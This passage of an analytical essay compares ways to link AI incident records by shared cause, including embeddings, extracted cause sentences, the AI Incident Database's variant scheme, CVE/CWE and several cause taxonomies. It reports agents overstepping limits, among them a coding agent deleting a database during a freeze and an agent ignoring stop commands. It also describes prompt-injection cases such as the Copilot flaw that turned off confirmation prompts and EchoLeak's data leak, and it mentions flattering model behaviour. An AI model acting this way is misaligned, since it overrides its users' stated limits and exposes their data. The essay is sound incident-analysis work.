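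The same researchers also examined 992 handwritten exam solutions, using nine ways of computing embeddings. If embeddings captured what graders care about, solutions with similar embeddings should have received similar scores. The best rank correlation was 0.198, where 1 means a perfect match in ordering and 0 means no relationship. This is weaker evidence about errors than the 20 statements, because two students can get the same score by making different mistakes.

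When researchers cluster incident records, the groups tend to follow topics. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, applied embeddings and density-based clustering to the AIID's reports and found groups for self-driving cars, robots and deepfakes. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) compared four clustering and topic-modelling methods on 3,494 OECD records. Six themes appeared consistently: autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and other generative AI, social media platforms, and algorithmic bias. This consistency makes it less likely that the themes were produced by one particular algorithm, but it is not evidence that the incidents within a theme share a cause, because all four methods worked from the same words.

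The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups media reports into 14 thematic clusters and tracks how coverage shifts between themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The clusters are useful for studying public attention, but for an engineer they have the same drawback as any grouping by harm, because incidents in the same cluster can have different causes. For example, a chatbot might endanger a child because its filter failed, because it lost track of the user's age, or because nobody had built a filter.

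Air accident records produce similar groups, even though investigators look into causes much more thoroughly than the AI press does. *Exploring Aviation Incident Narratives Using Topic Modeling and Clustering Techniques* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) applied older techniques, based on word frequencies and embeddings of single words, to more than 36,000 records from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Its clusters include "Runway Incidents" and "Landing Gear and Helicopter Rotor". Some of its topics, such as "Fuel System Issues", come closer to a cause, but an engine can lose fuel because the tank is empty, the pilot selected the wrong tank or a pipe is blocked, and each of these needs a different remedy.

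Reports of problems with the same cause can also differ in wording, as software developers know from bug reports. A single memory fault can crash one user's program and corrupt another user's file, and the two users' reports may share almost no wording. Embeddings help when people use different words for the same thing, such as "crashed" and "collided", but they help much less here because the two users saw different things happen. An accurate embedding should place their reports apart.

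### Embedding only the cause

One remedy is to remove the surface description before computing the embedding. A language model reads each report and writes a sentence about the cause, and the analyst embeds only that sentence.

In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Aldea (2025) used a small OpenAI model to extract the cause, impact, severity and repair from a public collection of software outage reports. The model's accuracy was above 80% on 34 reports that Aldea had labelled by hand. Aldea then embedded a short summary of each report's extracted details instead of the full report.

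The clusters were weak. The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster quality, compares a record's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it is near 1 when clusters are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Aldea's two HDBSCAN versions scored 0.02 and 0.03. DBSCAN scored 0.86, but only by leaving 97% of the incidents outside every cluster.

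Some of the groups still made sense. One had 55 incidents that mostly came from a lack of capacity, and another had 39 that mostly came from defective code. But a third combined 14 badly managed changes with 13 code defects, apparently because both had led to critical outages and similar repairs. This suggests that the summary should include only the cause. Impact and repair are easier to extract, but including them can bring back the grouping by outcome that the summary was supposed to remove.

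Aldea's experience also shows that reports often omit the cause. Of 1,268 outage reports with a description, Aldea kept only the 348 that were at least 750 characters long, because shorter ones typically announced a problem and its resolution without information an engineer could use. Even in the longer reports, excluding planned maintenance, the model classified 26% of causes as "Other", the option for cases that were ambiguous or lacked evidence.

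Without such an option, a language model may write a plausible cause that appears nowhere in the report. For the two Chicago delivery robots, only the title of the Serve record gives a cause, a failure to detect glass. A model that has to explain the Coco crash could reasonably infer that this robot missed the glass too. The two cause sentences would then be almost identical, as would their embeddings. This would look to an analyst like strong evidence of a shared cause, even though the model had created the link. The same could happen to every unexplained crash in the database, producing a large cluster that reflects the model's most common explanation for crashes.

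Telling the model to write "cause unknown" prevents the guess, but identical sentences have identical embeddings, so all the unexplained incidents would form a tight cluster of their own. One of Aldea's groups consists of major incidents with "unknown or other causes". An analyst should remove the unexplained incidents before clustering, and should also keep the passage each cause sentence is based on so that someone can check the sentence.

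The invented reports illustrate what embedding only the causes could achieve when the causes are known. Embedding the full texts would probably place A and B closest together, because they are articles about the same event. D would probably come next, because it also involves a coding agent and a deleted database. C, which is about an email archive, would probably be further away, near other stories about personal assistants. If only the cause sentences are embedded, the result depends heavily on how much detail the model includes in them.

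| Detail in the cause sentence | A: database deleted despite freeze | C: archive emptied | D: database deleted after planted instructions | Likely grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Coding agent ignored a freeze on production changes | Email assistant deleted messages it should only have suggested | Coding agent obeyed text planted on a web page | A with D, or none |
| Medium | System exceeded a limit that a person had stated | System exceeded a limit that a person had stated | System obeyed instructions planted by an outsider | A with C |
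| Low | AI agent took an unauthorised action | AI agent took an unauthorised action | AI agent took an unauthorised action | All three |

Only the medium level of detail keeps A and C together while separating them from D. An analyst can ask for that level, but only after deciding which distinctions matter. If the second journalist didn't mention the freeze in report B, the model might give B a different cause from A, even though both describe the same deletion. Merging duplicates first, and then extracting the cause from all the reports of an incident together, would avoid this.

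Incident A should be grouped with C if the repair is to training, and with D if the repair is to permissions. A single similarity score between A and D can't fit both groupings, even if the cause sentences are perfect. An analyst who cares about both repairs needs at least two cause sentences for each incident, one about the system's behaviour and one about its permissions, with a separate embedding for each.

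### Recasting the text before the search

Another remedy is to rewrite records to suit the question. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the AIID, warns its customers about past incidents relevant to the systems they run.

Incident reports and company records are hard to match as written because reports concentrate on the failure and often don't explain the system's purpose, while company records mix the purpose with details about data handling and approvals. Trustible uses a language model to turn both into short statements of intended use. For an incident, the model writes a statement that someone could plausibly have written before the system went into service. Trustible then embeds the statements and compares the embeddings. An incident in which a code-completion tool produced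 unlicensed code can therefore be matched to a company that uses a different tool for the same purpose.

Kornilova and colleagues explain that matching by vendor or product name would be less reliable because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and most of those incidents are irrelevant to any one customer. A search by name would also miss incidents involving other companies' models, whose users may face much the same risk as the customer.

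They give no accuracy figures and acknowledge that the language model may misrepresent a system's purpose. The method also matches incidents by what the systems are used for, rather than by cause. A and D would match because both systems write and run code, and C would match other email assistants. A company about to deploy a coding agent would want to see both A and D, whatever their causes. But a developer trying to find out why systems exceed stated limits would still miss the link between A and C.

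The developer could adapt the idea by writing a query that describes the suspected cause, such as "the system exceeded a limit that the user had stated", and searching for incidents with similar cause sentences. This takes little effort and is easy to check, but it finds only causes that someone already suspects. Any mistake in the cause sentences also affects the search results. Guessing a system's purpose is less risky than guessing the cause of an incident, because what a system was doing usually indicates what it was for, while the same crash can have many explanations.

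### Clustering along a chosen dimension

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) replaces the unlabeled numbers in an embedding with labeled features. A language model reads the text, and a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the model's internal activity into up to 65,536 features, most of them inactive for any given token. Another language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't. A document's value for a feature is the feature's highest value across the document's tokens. An analyst can then keep only the features whose labels match a chosen phrase and cluster documents by how many of those features they share.

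The researchers tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times, and so did an embedding model told to group them by reasoning style. When the researchers kept only the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups followed style instead. For example, one group contained solutions that moved from "first" to "then", and another contained those that explained each step with "so" or "since".

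This is the most direct evidence that an analyst can steer similarity away from topic, but the groups were not clearly distinct. When a language model saw only the descriptions of the clusters, it assigned between 55% and 75% of the mathematics solutions to the correct cluster. For film summaries clustered by how they described the characters, the figure for one group was only 17%. The method also failed to recover known categories of sentiment and emotion in tweets. As a possible reason, Jiang and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness more clearly than it separates sadness from surprise. Similarly, an autoencoder with many features for hacking and few for ignored instructions could divide incidents like D finely while missing what A and C have in common.

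Jiang and colleagues did not test the method on incidents or causes, and it may work less well on news articles than on their own data. When they searched for text "stuck in a repetitive loop", their method returned text that repeated itself, while an ordinary embedding returned text about repetition. An article about report A, however, only describes an agent ignoring a freeze. The method would probably work better on the agent's own logs, which record the behaviour directly, but the public databases consist mainly of news.

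Using each feature's highest value among all tokens creates another risk. If an article about A mentions prompt injection once as background, the prompt injection feature could become active for the whole article and make A resemble D. But the method doesn't write a new account of the incident, so it can't invent a cause when the article doesn't give one.

### Asking a language model to compare incidents

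The most flexible remedy is to give a language model two incident records and ask whether they have the same cause. The model can then consider details that a short summary would leave out. This might work, since Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer cite earlier work in which language models applied grading criteria to students' solutions instead of relying on similar wording. They recommend direct comparison as a benchmark for small samples, and Russo and colleagues suggest using language models to find deeper causal links, but neither team tested the idea. Databases such as the OECD's already use language models to compare records, but only to decide whether they describe the same event.

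Comparing every pair of incidents gets expensive as a collection grows, because n incidents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The AIID had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, which form 932,295 pairs. At a tenth of a cent per comparison, checking them all would cost about $930, which many organisations could afford. RiskNet's 54,386 clusters form about 1.5 billion pairs, which would cost about $1.5 million to check.

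One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use embeddings to find, say, the ten nearest neighbours of each incident and have the language model compare the incident with only those. For the AIID, this would take at most 13,660 comparisons. But if the embeddings come from the full reports, C may not be among A's neighbours, and then the model would never compare the two. Embedding cause sentences instead would help, provided that the reports contain causes.

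Giving a model many records at once and asking for patterns avoids comparing them in pairs, but it can be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues planted unusual combinations of features in batches of 1,000 texts and asked a language model to list the combinations. With 10 planted texts per batch, the model listed baseball rules written in slang in all ten batches, but Croatian text full of emojis in only one. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a low-cost model from 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, a recurring cause could easily be as rare as those planted texts and much less conspicuous.

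Accuracy on single pairs can also be misleading. If a model wrongly linked only 1% of unrelated pairs, it would produce about 9,300 false links across the AIID, where nearly all pairs are presumably unrelated. Each incident would have an average of nearly 14 false links. Joining every linked incident would then merge most of the database into one group, much as chained matches did in RiskNet.

Asking a language model for a shared cause can encourage such errors. Almost any two AI incidents have something in common at a high enough level, such as "insufficient testing" or "inadequate oversight", and the model can usually offer one of these. Under a stricter prompt, the model would have to name one practical change that would have made both incidents less likely, and quote the passage in each record that supports its answer. It could also answer that the records don't contain enough information,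 which would be the right answer for the two Chicago robots.

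## Tracking repeats of a known incident

Comparing texts may suggest that two events have the same cause, but someone then has to record the link so that others can find, check and correct it. The AIID's main tool for this is the "variant", a repeat that editors list under the first incident of its kind. Variants suit repeated failures of one product, but they can't record a cause that several products share. Computer security has a better way of recording shared causes.

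### The 2022 proposal

By late 2022, the AIID had more than 300 incidents and faced two problems. Reports of dangers that had not yet led to a known harm were accumulating in the review queue, and some AI systems could produce more harmful events than editors could catalog individually. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a new category for each problem.

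The first new category was the "issue", an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier describes an issue, because nobody has yet used the trick to cause a crash. McGregor and colleagues also hoped the category would encourage disclosure. If countries began to punish companies for hiding incidents, a company could report a problem first and leave its classification for later.

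The main example was a facial recognition system that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but none described a known misidentification, so the editors had not accepted it as an incident. It could enter the database as an issue instead.

The same example led to the second category. If someone did report every misidentification, giving each a separate number would overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore defined a variant as an incident with the same causative factors as a known incident, similar harms and the same intelligent systems. They argued that every misidentification at the checkpoints would qualify. That seems a little hasty, since a system could misidentify one person because of poor light and another because of an old photograph. Even in the example that motivated the definition, they inferred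 that the causes were the same because the system was the same.

Variants also needed identifiers, so the proposal included the format NAMESPACE:INCIDENT.VARIANT. The namespace identifies the organisation that issues the number. For example, AIID:541.2 would be the second variant of the AIID's Incident 541. A number with no variant part would still refer to the original incident, so older citations would remain valid. The AIID was the only namespace at the time, but the format would let national databases issue their own numbers without clashes.

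In a blog post about the proposal, McGregor and colleagues added that collecting variants would provide large sets of inputs that had led to harm, for use in safety tests. They also expected generative AI to make the curve of new incidents "vertical". Incident numbers have instead risen by about 30 a month from just over 400 in December 2022. This rate probably reflects how much the editors can process more than how often AI systems fail.

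### How editors treat repeats today

According to a notice on the database's incident pages, including the one for *Incident 541*, variants are listed under the first similar incident submitted and don't need to have been reported outside the database. A user can therefore add a repeat that no newspaper covered. That could help correct the bias towards famous events, but a variant may be based on one person's unconfirmed account.

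Variants do not seem to have become a major part of the database. Two years after the proposal, Paeth and colleagues still described them as a "potential way" to index repeated failures. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists 15 public tools and views, including charts of incident growth, reporting delays and word counts. None is for variants, so readers can't use these tools to find out how many variants exist.

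Editors often give a repeat its own incident number instead. Incident 541 concerns Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer presented cases that ChatGPT had invented. Another court later sanctioned a lawyer in Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines over citation errors from ChatGPT. The product, the apparent failure and the harm to the proceedings all match, so the second case looks like a variant of the first. But it has its own number, 1577, in Atherton's list of additions from the summer of 2026.

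Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors allows a new incident when combining repeats would hide different actors, places, official responses or historical significance. The separate record would help someone studying how courts punish lawyers, but anyone counting the variants of Incident 541 would miss the Frontier case.

The same list includes at least nine entries about legal errors that AI reportedly introduced into court proceedings. Only three titles name a product (ChatGPT, Claude Console and Westlaw CoCounsel), and the others refer to AI in general. An editor can't establish that two incidents involve the same system if nobody has disclosed which tool the lawyers used. For such cases, the guide recommends a looser "related incident" link. Editors can use this link for a shared mechanism, company, campaign, lawsuit or response, and the guide warns against treating it as proof of a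 common cause.

Editors sometimes combine repeats under one ID without using variants. Incident 1547, for example, covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Two court filings, by contrast, may get separate IDs, so the number of incident IDs is a poor measure of how often a failure has recurred.

The definition has also become less strict. In 2022 a variant had to have the same causative factors as the known incident, but under the 2026 guide the factors need only be "substantially similar". This is more realistic because most reports contain little information about causes, but two careful editors could now disagree about whether an incident is a variant of another.

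### Applying the definition to the invented reports

The invented reports don't name any products, so to test the definition on them, we assume that A and D involve the same coding agent and that C involves another company's email assistant. The table compares C, D and two more invented events with A.

| Event compared with A | Same system? | Similar causes? | Similar harms? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
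| B: second article about the deletion in A | Same event | Same event | Same event | Another report on A's incident |
| Same agent deletes another company's database during a freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Variant |
| Same agent makes a payment that its user had forbidden | Yes | Yes | No | Separate incident |
| C: email archive emptied | No | Yes | Partly | Separate incident |
| D: database deleted after planted instructions | Yes | No | Yes | Separate incident |

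The definition correctly separates D from A, although both involve the same agent and a lost database. But a developer studying why AI systems exceed stated limits would want A grouped with the second deletion, the forbidden payment and C, and the variant rule groups it only with the second deletion. Two of the rule's three conditions, system and harm, come from the surface description, and incidents that share a cause across different products always fail the system condition.

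Grouping repeats by product can make a widespread failure look minor. If six products each exceeded a stated limit twice, and editors consistently recorded repeats as variants, the database would show six incidents with one variant each. Twelve such failures in one product would appear as one incident with eleven variants, which looks far more alarming. Yet the failures across six products would be better evidence of a problem with how developers in general train these systems.

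### Deciding what counts as the same system

The same-system condition can be harder to check than it looks, because a product can change without changing its name. A 2025 New York Times article in the AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI's adjustments to ChatGPT that year inadvertently destabilised some users. An early sign came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, said the company had not seen this behaviour before.

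Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with the same name in 2026. The risk also arises over much shorter periods. Atherton's list has at least seven entries, dated from February 2025 to April 2026, that mention ChatGPT in connection with violence, stalking or suicide. None of their titles gives a version, though another entry's title names a particular model, GPT-4o. If an update introduced a fault and a later one removed it, the incidents it caused would cluster between the two updates, but only someone with a record of the versions could recognise the pattern.

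Two versions could be treated as one system if the same repair would have helped both. By this test, they may count as one system for one cause but not for another. A missing confirmation step could persist through five versions of the underlying model, while a tendency to flatter users might appear or disappear with a single update. Outsiders rarely know enough to apply the test, so a database should store the product name, model version and date separately, and leave the version blank if it is undisclosed.

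The reverse problem arises when many products run on one base model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their own software. Suppose the coding agent in A and the email assistant in C use the same one. The AIID's current guide counts interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows as part of an AI system, so A and C would still involve different systems. But McGregor and colleagues also wanted to collect variants for whole types of model, such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. On that reading, A and C might involve the same system.

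Which reading is right depends on the fault. The model is the right unit if the fault lies in how a developer trained it, while the product is the right unit if a company gave its agent the wrong permissions, so a database needs to record both. However, companies often don't disclose which base model they use, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a system's style or from market share. Even a confirmed match would be modest evidence of a shared cause. Two incidents involving a very popular model may have nothing else in common, just as two drug reports may have little in common beyond coming from the United States.

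Long episodes are also hard to divide into incidents. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues explain that nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended. The AIID has one number for the whole scandal, but each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident. Paeth and colleagues add that a system may change during a long episode, so the cause may change too.

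The current guide lets editors give separate incident numbers to a whole campaign, such as a series of fake political videos, and to any event within it that is worth finding separately. Editors then link the two as related incidents. This preserves useful detail, but anyone who counts incidents by number will count the event twice. A link that meant "part of" would let a program avoid the double count.

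### Separate names for flaws and kinds of flaw

Computer security uses two lists. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a particular flaw in particular software, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. An entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes a kind of weakness that can occur in many products. Mapping CVE numbers to CWE entries can connect flaws in unrelated products that share a kind of weakness. Variants can't make this kind of connection.

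Prompt injection, the attack in report D, has its own entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It falls under CWE-77, a broader entry for command injection in any kind of software.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how a mapping can be correct but too general. Planted text could cause the assistant to turn off its confirmation prompts and then run commands on a developer's computer. Microsoft's record for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, describes it as command injection, a broader category than CWE-1427, so someone who searched only for CWE-1427 could miss it. Analysts could also reasonably disagree about the main weakness, because the attack needed both a model that followed planted text and a program that let the model change a safety setting. Denying the model access to that setting would have blocked this route even if the model still followed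 planted text.

If analysts later choose a more specific entry, the CVE number stays the same, so articles and repair notices that cite it don't need to change. By contrast, the AIID's variant format puts the classification inside the name. If an investigation found that AIID:541.2 had a different cause from Incident 541, editors would have to renumber it or keep a misleading number. The format also gives each variant only one parent, although an incident may have several causes.

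The US National Vulnerability Database assigns one placeholder to flaws with too little information to classify and another to flaws that fit none of the categories it uses. An AI incident database would benefit from the same distinction. Its maintainers could then see how many incidents need more investigation and how many are explained but need a better list of categories.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already applies part of this approach to AI. Its entry AVID-2022-V001 covers gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and two supporting records measure the bias in different settings with different data. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities but only ten supporting records on AVID's website, so the database doesn't yet provide much evidence about recurrence. Because the entry names one model, the same bias in another model would need a new entry. AVID's categories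 could connect the two entries, but a category such as "group fairness" describes the effect of a failure rather than its cause.

Neither CVE nor CWE assigns numbers to individual events, though thousands of break-ins may exploit the same CVE. AI flaws are also harder to isolate than most software flaws. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and publish a patch, but a model's tendency to exceed stated limits may have no single location and may weaken or strengthen with each round of training. An AI scheme can keep names separate from classifications, as CVE and CWE do, but it has to begin with events.

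### What an AI scheme would need

Each event should have a permanent number that isn't based on its cause. The AI Incident Database already comes close to this for ordinary incidents. Its *Researchers* page still lists a 2016 chatbot contest as Incident 21, with a note that editors have downgraded it to an issue.

Each cause should have its own entry, and an event should be able to link to several causes. The links for the invented reports might look like this, where E1 is the deletion in reports A and B, E2 is the emptied archive in C, and E3 is the deletion in D.

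| Event | Cause entry | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | System exceeded a limit that a person had stated | High | The company had announced a freeze |
| E1 | Agent had the right to delete production data | High | The deletion succeeded |
| E2 | System exceeded a limit that a person had stated | High | The user had asked only for suggestions |
| E2 | System obeyed planted instructions | Low | An email could have contained them, but nobody has published the logs |
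| E3 | System obeyed planted instructions | High | Investigators found the web page |
| E3 | Agent had the right to delete production data | High | The deletion succeeded |

E1 now connects to E2 through one cause and to E3 through another, so nobody has to decide which of the two it resembles more. If the email company later publishes its logs and they contain a planted instruction, an editor can raise the confidence of one link and reconsider another without renumbering E2. The confidence levels also let an analyst give a range. In this table, planted instructions very probably caused one event, and possibly two.

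The database also needs a history of merges and splits. When the AIID merges two records, it redirects the retired number to the surviving one. Splits are harder, because an old citation could refer to either of the new records. A page for the retired number could list both new records, with the date and reason for the split. Atherton and McGregor caution that merging the names of companies or products can change totals without any new incidents. With a dated history, a reader could reconstruct an earlier total and see whether a rise came from new failures or from editing.

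This matters more when several organisations keep records. Slides McGregor presented to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, plus about 23 in incident reporting more broadly. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would set the minimum data needed to describe an AI incident. According to NIST, it does not cover how to design or run a reporting system. Two databases could therefore follow the standard and still give the same event unrelated numbers, unless they also exchange links that identify their records as the same event.

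## Coding the causes of incidents

A cause code is a label from a fixed list that records one causal factor of an incident. An analyst can filter a database by code to find incidents with a common cause, even when the reports use different words and involve different products. The cause entries proposed above for the deleted database and the emptied archive are codes of this kind. But someone has to choose the codes for each incident, often from a news story with little technical detail, and the list has to separate causes that need different repairs. Existing lists vary widely in how well they do this.

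### From a narrative to codes

Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) uses this case, AIID Incident 72, to demonstrate the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Its three layers record what a system was for, how its developers built it, and the technical reasons it failed.

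A coder starts by marking useful passages in the reports. For Incident 72, the goal is plainly translation. One passage mentions that Facebook had recently switched to neural machine translation, which supports the method code "neural network". Another explains that Arabic has many dialects, which translation software often handles poorly. But no passage explains why the software got this phrase wrong, so the coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and considers what specialists know about the weaknesses of translation models. The coder then assigns two failure codes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

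The coder then links each code to the passages that support it, writes a comment explaining the choice, and marks the code as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a potential failure as one that probably did.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the method on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Just over half of the labels were "potential", even though the coders were experts in machine learning. Incidents received an average of 3.78 failure codes each. Coding took 20 to 30 minutes per incident when the coder had to create new codes, and three to five minutes when suitable codes already existed.

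The two confidence labels matter even more for links than for single incidents, because a link depends on two codes. Suppose that a "known" code is correct 95% of the time and a "potential" code 60% of the time (both figures are invented), and that errors are independent. When two incidents share a code, the chance that both codes are correct is about 90% if they are known but only 36% if they are potential. An analyst who ignores the labels will treat some weak links as strong ones.

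Coders who look up earlier incidents may also repeat earlier guesses. If one coder guesses that a translation error came from limited training data, the next coder to see a translation error may find that guess and copy it. The database will then show two incidents with the same cause, although the only evidence for the link is that both systems translate text. An analyst can read the coders' comments and set aside any code based only on earlier cases.

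### Codes that cover too much

The most common failure code in GMF is "generalization failure", meaning that a system coped badly with situations unlike those in its training data. The AIID page lists it as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24. The 68 known cases alone form 2,278 pairs. The code could accurately describe both a car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry and a chatbot that misunderstands a rare dialect, but no single practical change would fix both.

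GMF also reflects the systems that were common when its coders did most of their work. The goals it records most often are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24, while code generation appears as a potential goal in just one. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the whole database. They also ask how a taxonomy can keep up with changing technology without constant revisions that would make old and new records hard to compare.

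The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser, with three variables: the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). *The AI risk repository* (2024) introduced it to sort risks described in documents, and its coders applied it to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks they had collected. MIT's incident tracker now uses the same variables for events that have already happened.

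Three variables with three values each give 27 combinations, but most of these are rare among incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only 2% of the tracker's 1,600 incidents arose before deployment. Nearly all the incidents must therefore fall into the remaining nine combinations, an average of about 174 each. About half the incidents are intentional, and nearly all of these fall into just three combinations, one for each value of the entity responsible, so at least one combination probably has more than 250 incidents.

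Among the invented reports, A (the database deleted during a freeze) and C (the emptied email archive) would probably both count as AI, unintentional and after deployment. D (the database deleted after planted instructions) could count as human and intentional, because an outsider planted the instructions. A developer studying ignored limits would want A and C together and D apart, but the group containing A and C would also include robotaxi crashes and bad medical advice from chatbots. The AI Incident Database defines the entity as whichever one is presented as the main cause, so D could join that group if an article presented the agent as the main cause for obeying the planted text.

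Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, call the MIT factors coarse-grained and offer a more detailed list of 14 failure modes in four categories, which they identified in 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They gave each incident as many modes as applied. Use failures appeared in 301 incidents, development and evaluation failures in 118, design failures in 112, and release failures in nine.

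This list works well for the court filings that the AIID's variants failed to connect. When a lawyer submits cases that a chatbot invented, the incident receives two codes: "hallucination" for the system's false output and "improper use" for the lawyer's failure to check it. Li and colleagues argue that both were necessary for the harm. Both codes would fit Mata v. Avianca, the later Frontier Airlines case, and a filing by a lawyer who never disclosed which tool was involved.

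The largest mode, "malicious use", is much less informative. It covers 198 incidents, 40% of the total, including deepfake calls from supposed executives, fake political videos and sexual images of real people. A company can reduce its losses from fake calls by confirming payments through a second channel, but this doesn't help a person whose face appears in a pornographic image. Li and colleagues warn that they can seldom infer causation from incident reports, and they describe their analysis as strictly correlative.

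Their list also has no mode that fits A or C well. The closest is probably "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that fail to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. Agents that write and run software were almost absent from the data. Only three of the 499 incidents involved code as an output, and the researchers counted them as text.

The later Carnegie Mellon taxonomy by Wang and colleagues does cover agents. They sorted 695 incidents into 12 modes, going through more than sixteen rounds of revision, and often split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. This resembles defining a shared cause by the change that would have helped, except that it considers only changes to the user's controls. As a result, their examples of agents that destroyed data are spread over five modes:

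- Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze, illustrates "insufficient control".
- A Cursor agent, which deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, illustrates "no timely intervention".
- Claude Cowork, which removed a folder of family photographs while its user could not see what it was deleting, illustrates "limited visibility".
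- An OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails after commands to stop illustrates "intervention or handoff failure".
- Google's Antigravity agent, which erased a drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, illustrates "no effective repair".

These distinctions would help someone designing an undo button or a progress display, but a developer who wanted to know why agents delete things they shouldn't would have to regroup the five cases. An incident can have several modes, so some of the five may also share a code, but that code would still describe what the user lacked rather than why the agent acted as it did.

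### What a coder needs to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three groups and connects each kind of cause to the records that could reveal it. System factors come from how developers built the agent, so they stay the same wherever it runs. Contextual factors come from a particular task or setting. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

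| Group | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting software, system documents, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | User prompts, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, access requirements and errors |
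| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out actions | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, although the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an action.

Report A shows why the logs matter, because it records only that the agent deleted a database during a freeze. The agent may have overlooked the notice of the freeze, which would be an observation error. It may have read the notice but assumed that it covered only new features, an error of understanding. Or it may have understood the freeze but put finishing its task first, an error of decision-making. The remedies could be, respectively, better handling of long instructions, a clearer notice, or a change in training. Only the decision-making error would clearly be an alignment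 failure, because the other two might come from an inability to do the task properly.

The link between A and C therefore depends on details that neither report provides. If the coding agent lost track of the freeze and the email assistant knowingly went beyond its instructions, the code "stated limit overridden" would be accurate for both but cover two different faults.

The same difficulty arises in a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending the office assistant an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a contextual factor (the malicious email) and a system factor (filters that caught neither the instructions nor the leak), but not the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway,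 and each explanation would link EchoLeak to a different set of incidents.

System factors are especially useful for linking incidents because a single one can cause a whole class of them. They can also be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A coder outside the company would have had no practical way to identify that combination from users' complaints.

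Even when the right logs exist, they may not be kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when they violated its policies. If the archive in C disappeared two months after the database in A, the logs of the first incident might be gone before anyone thought to compare the two. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases.

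Causes are easier to code when someone has already investigated the incident. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production failures into 23 fairly specific modes, such as endless retries, but it includes only incidents with a documented analysis of the root cause.

### Recording the trigger separately from the setting

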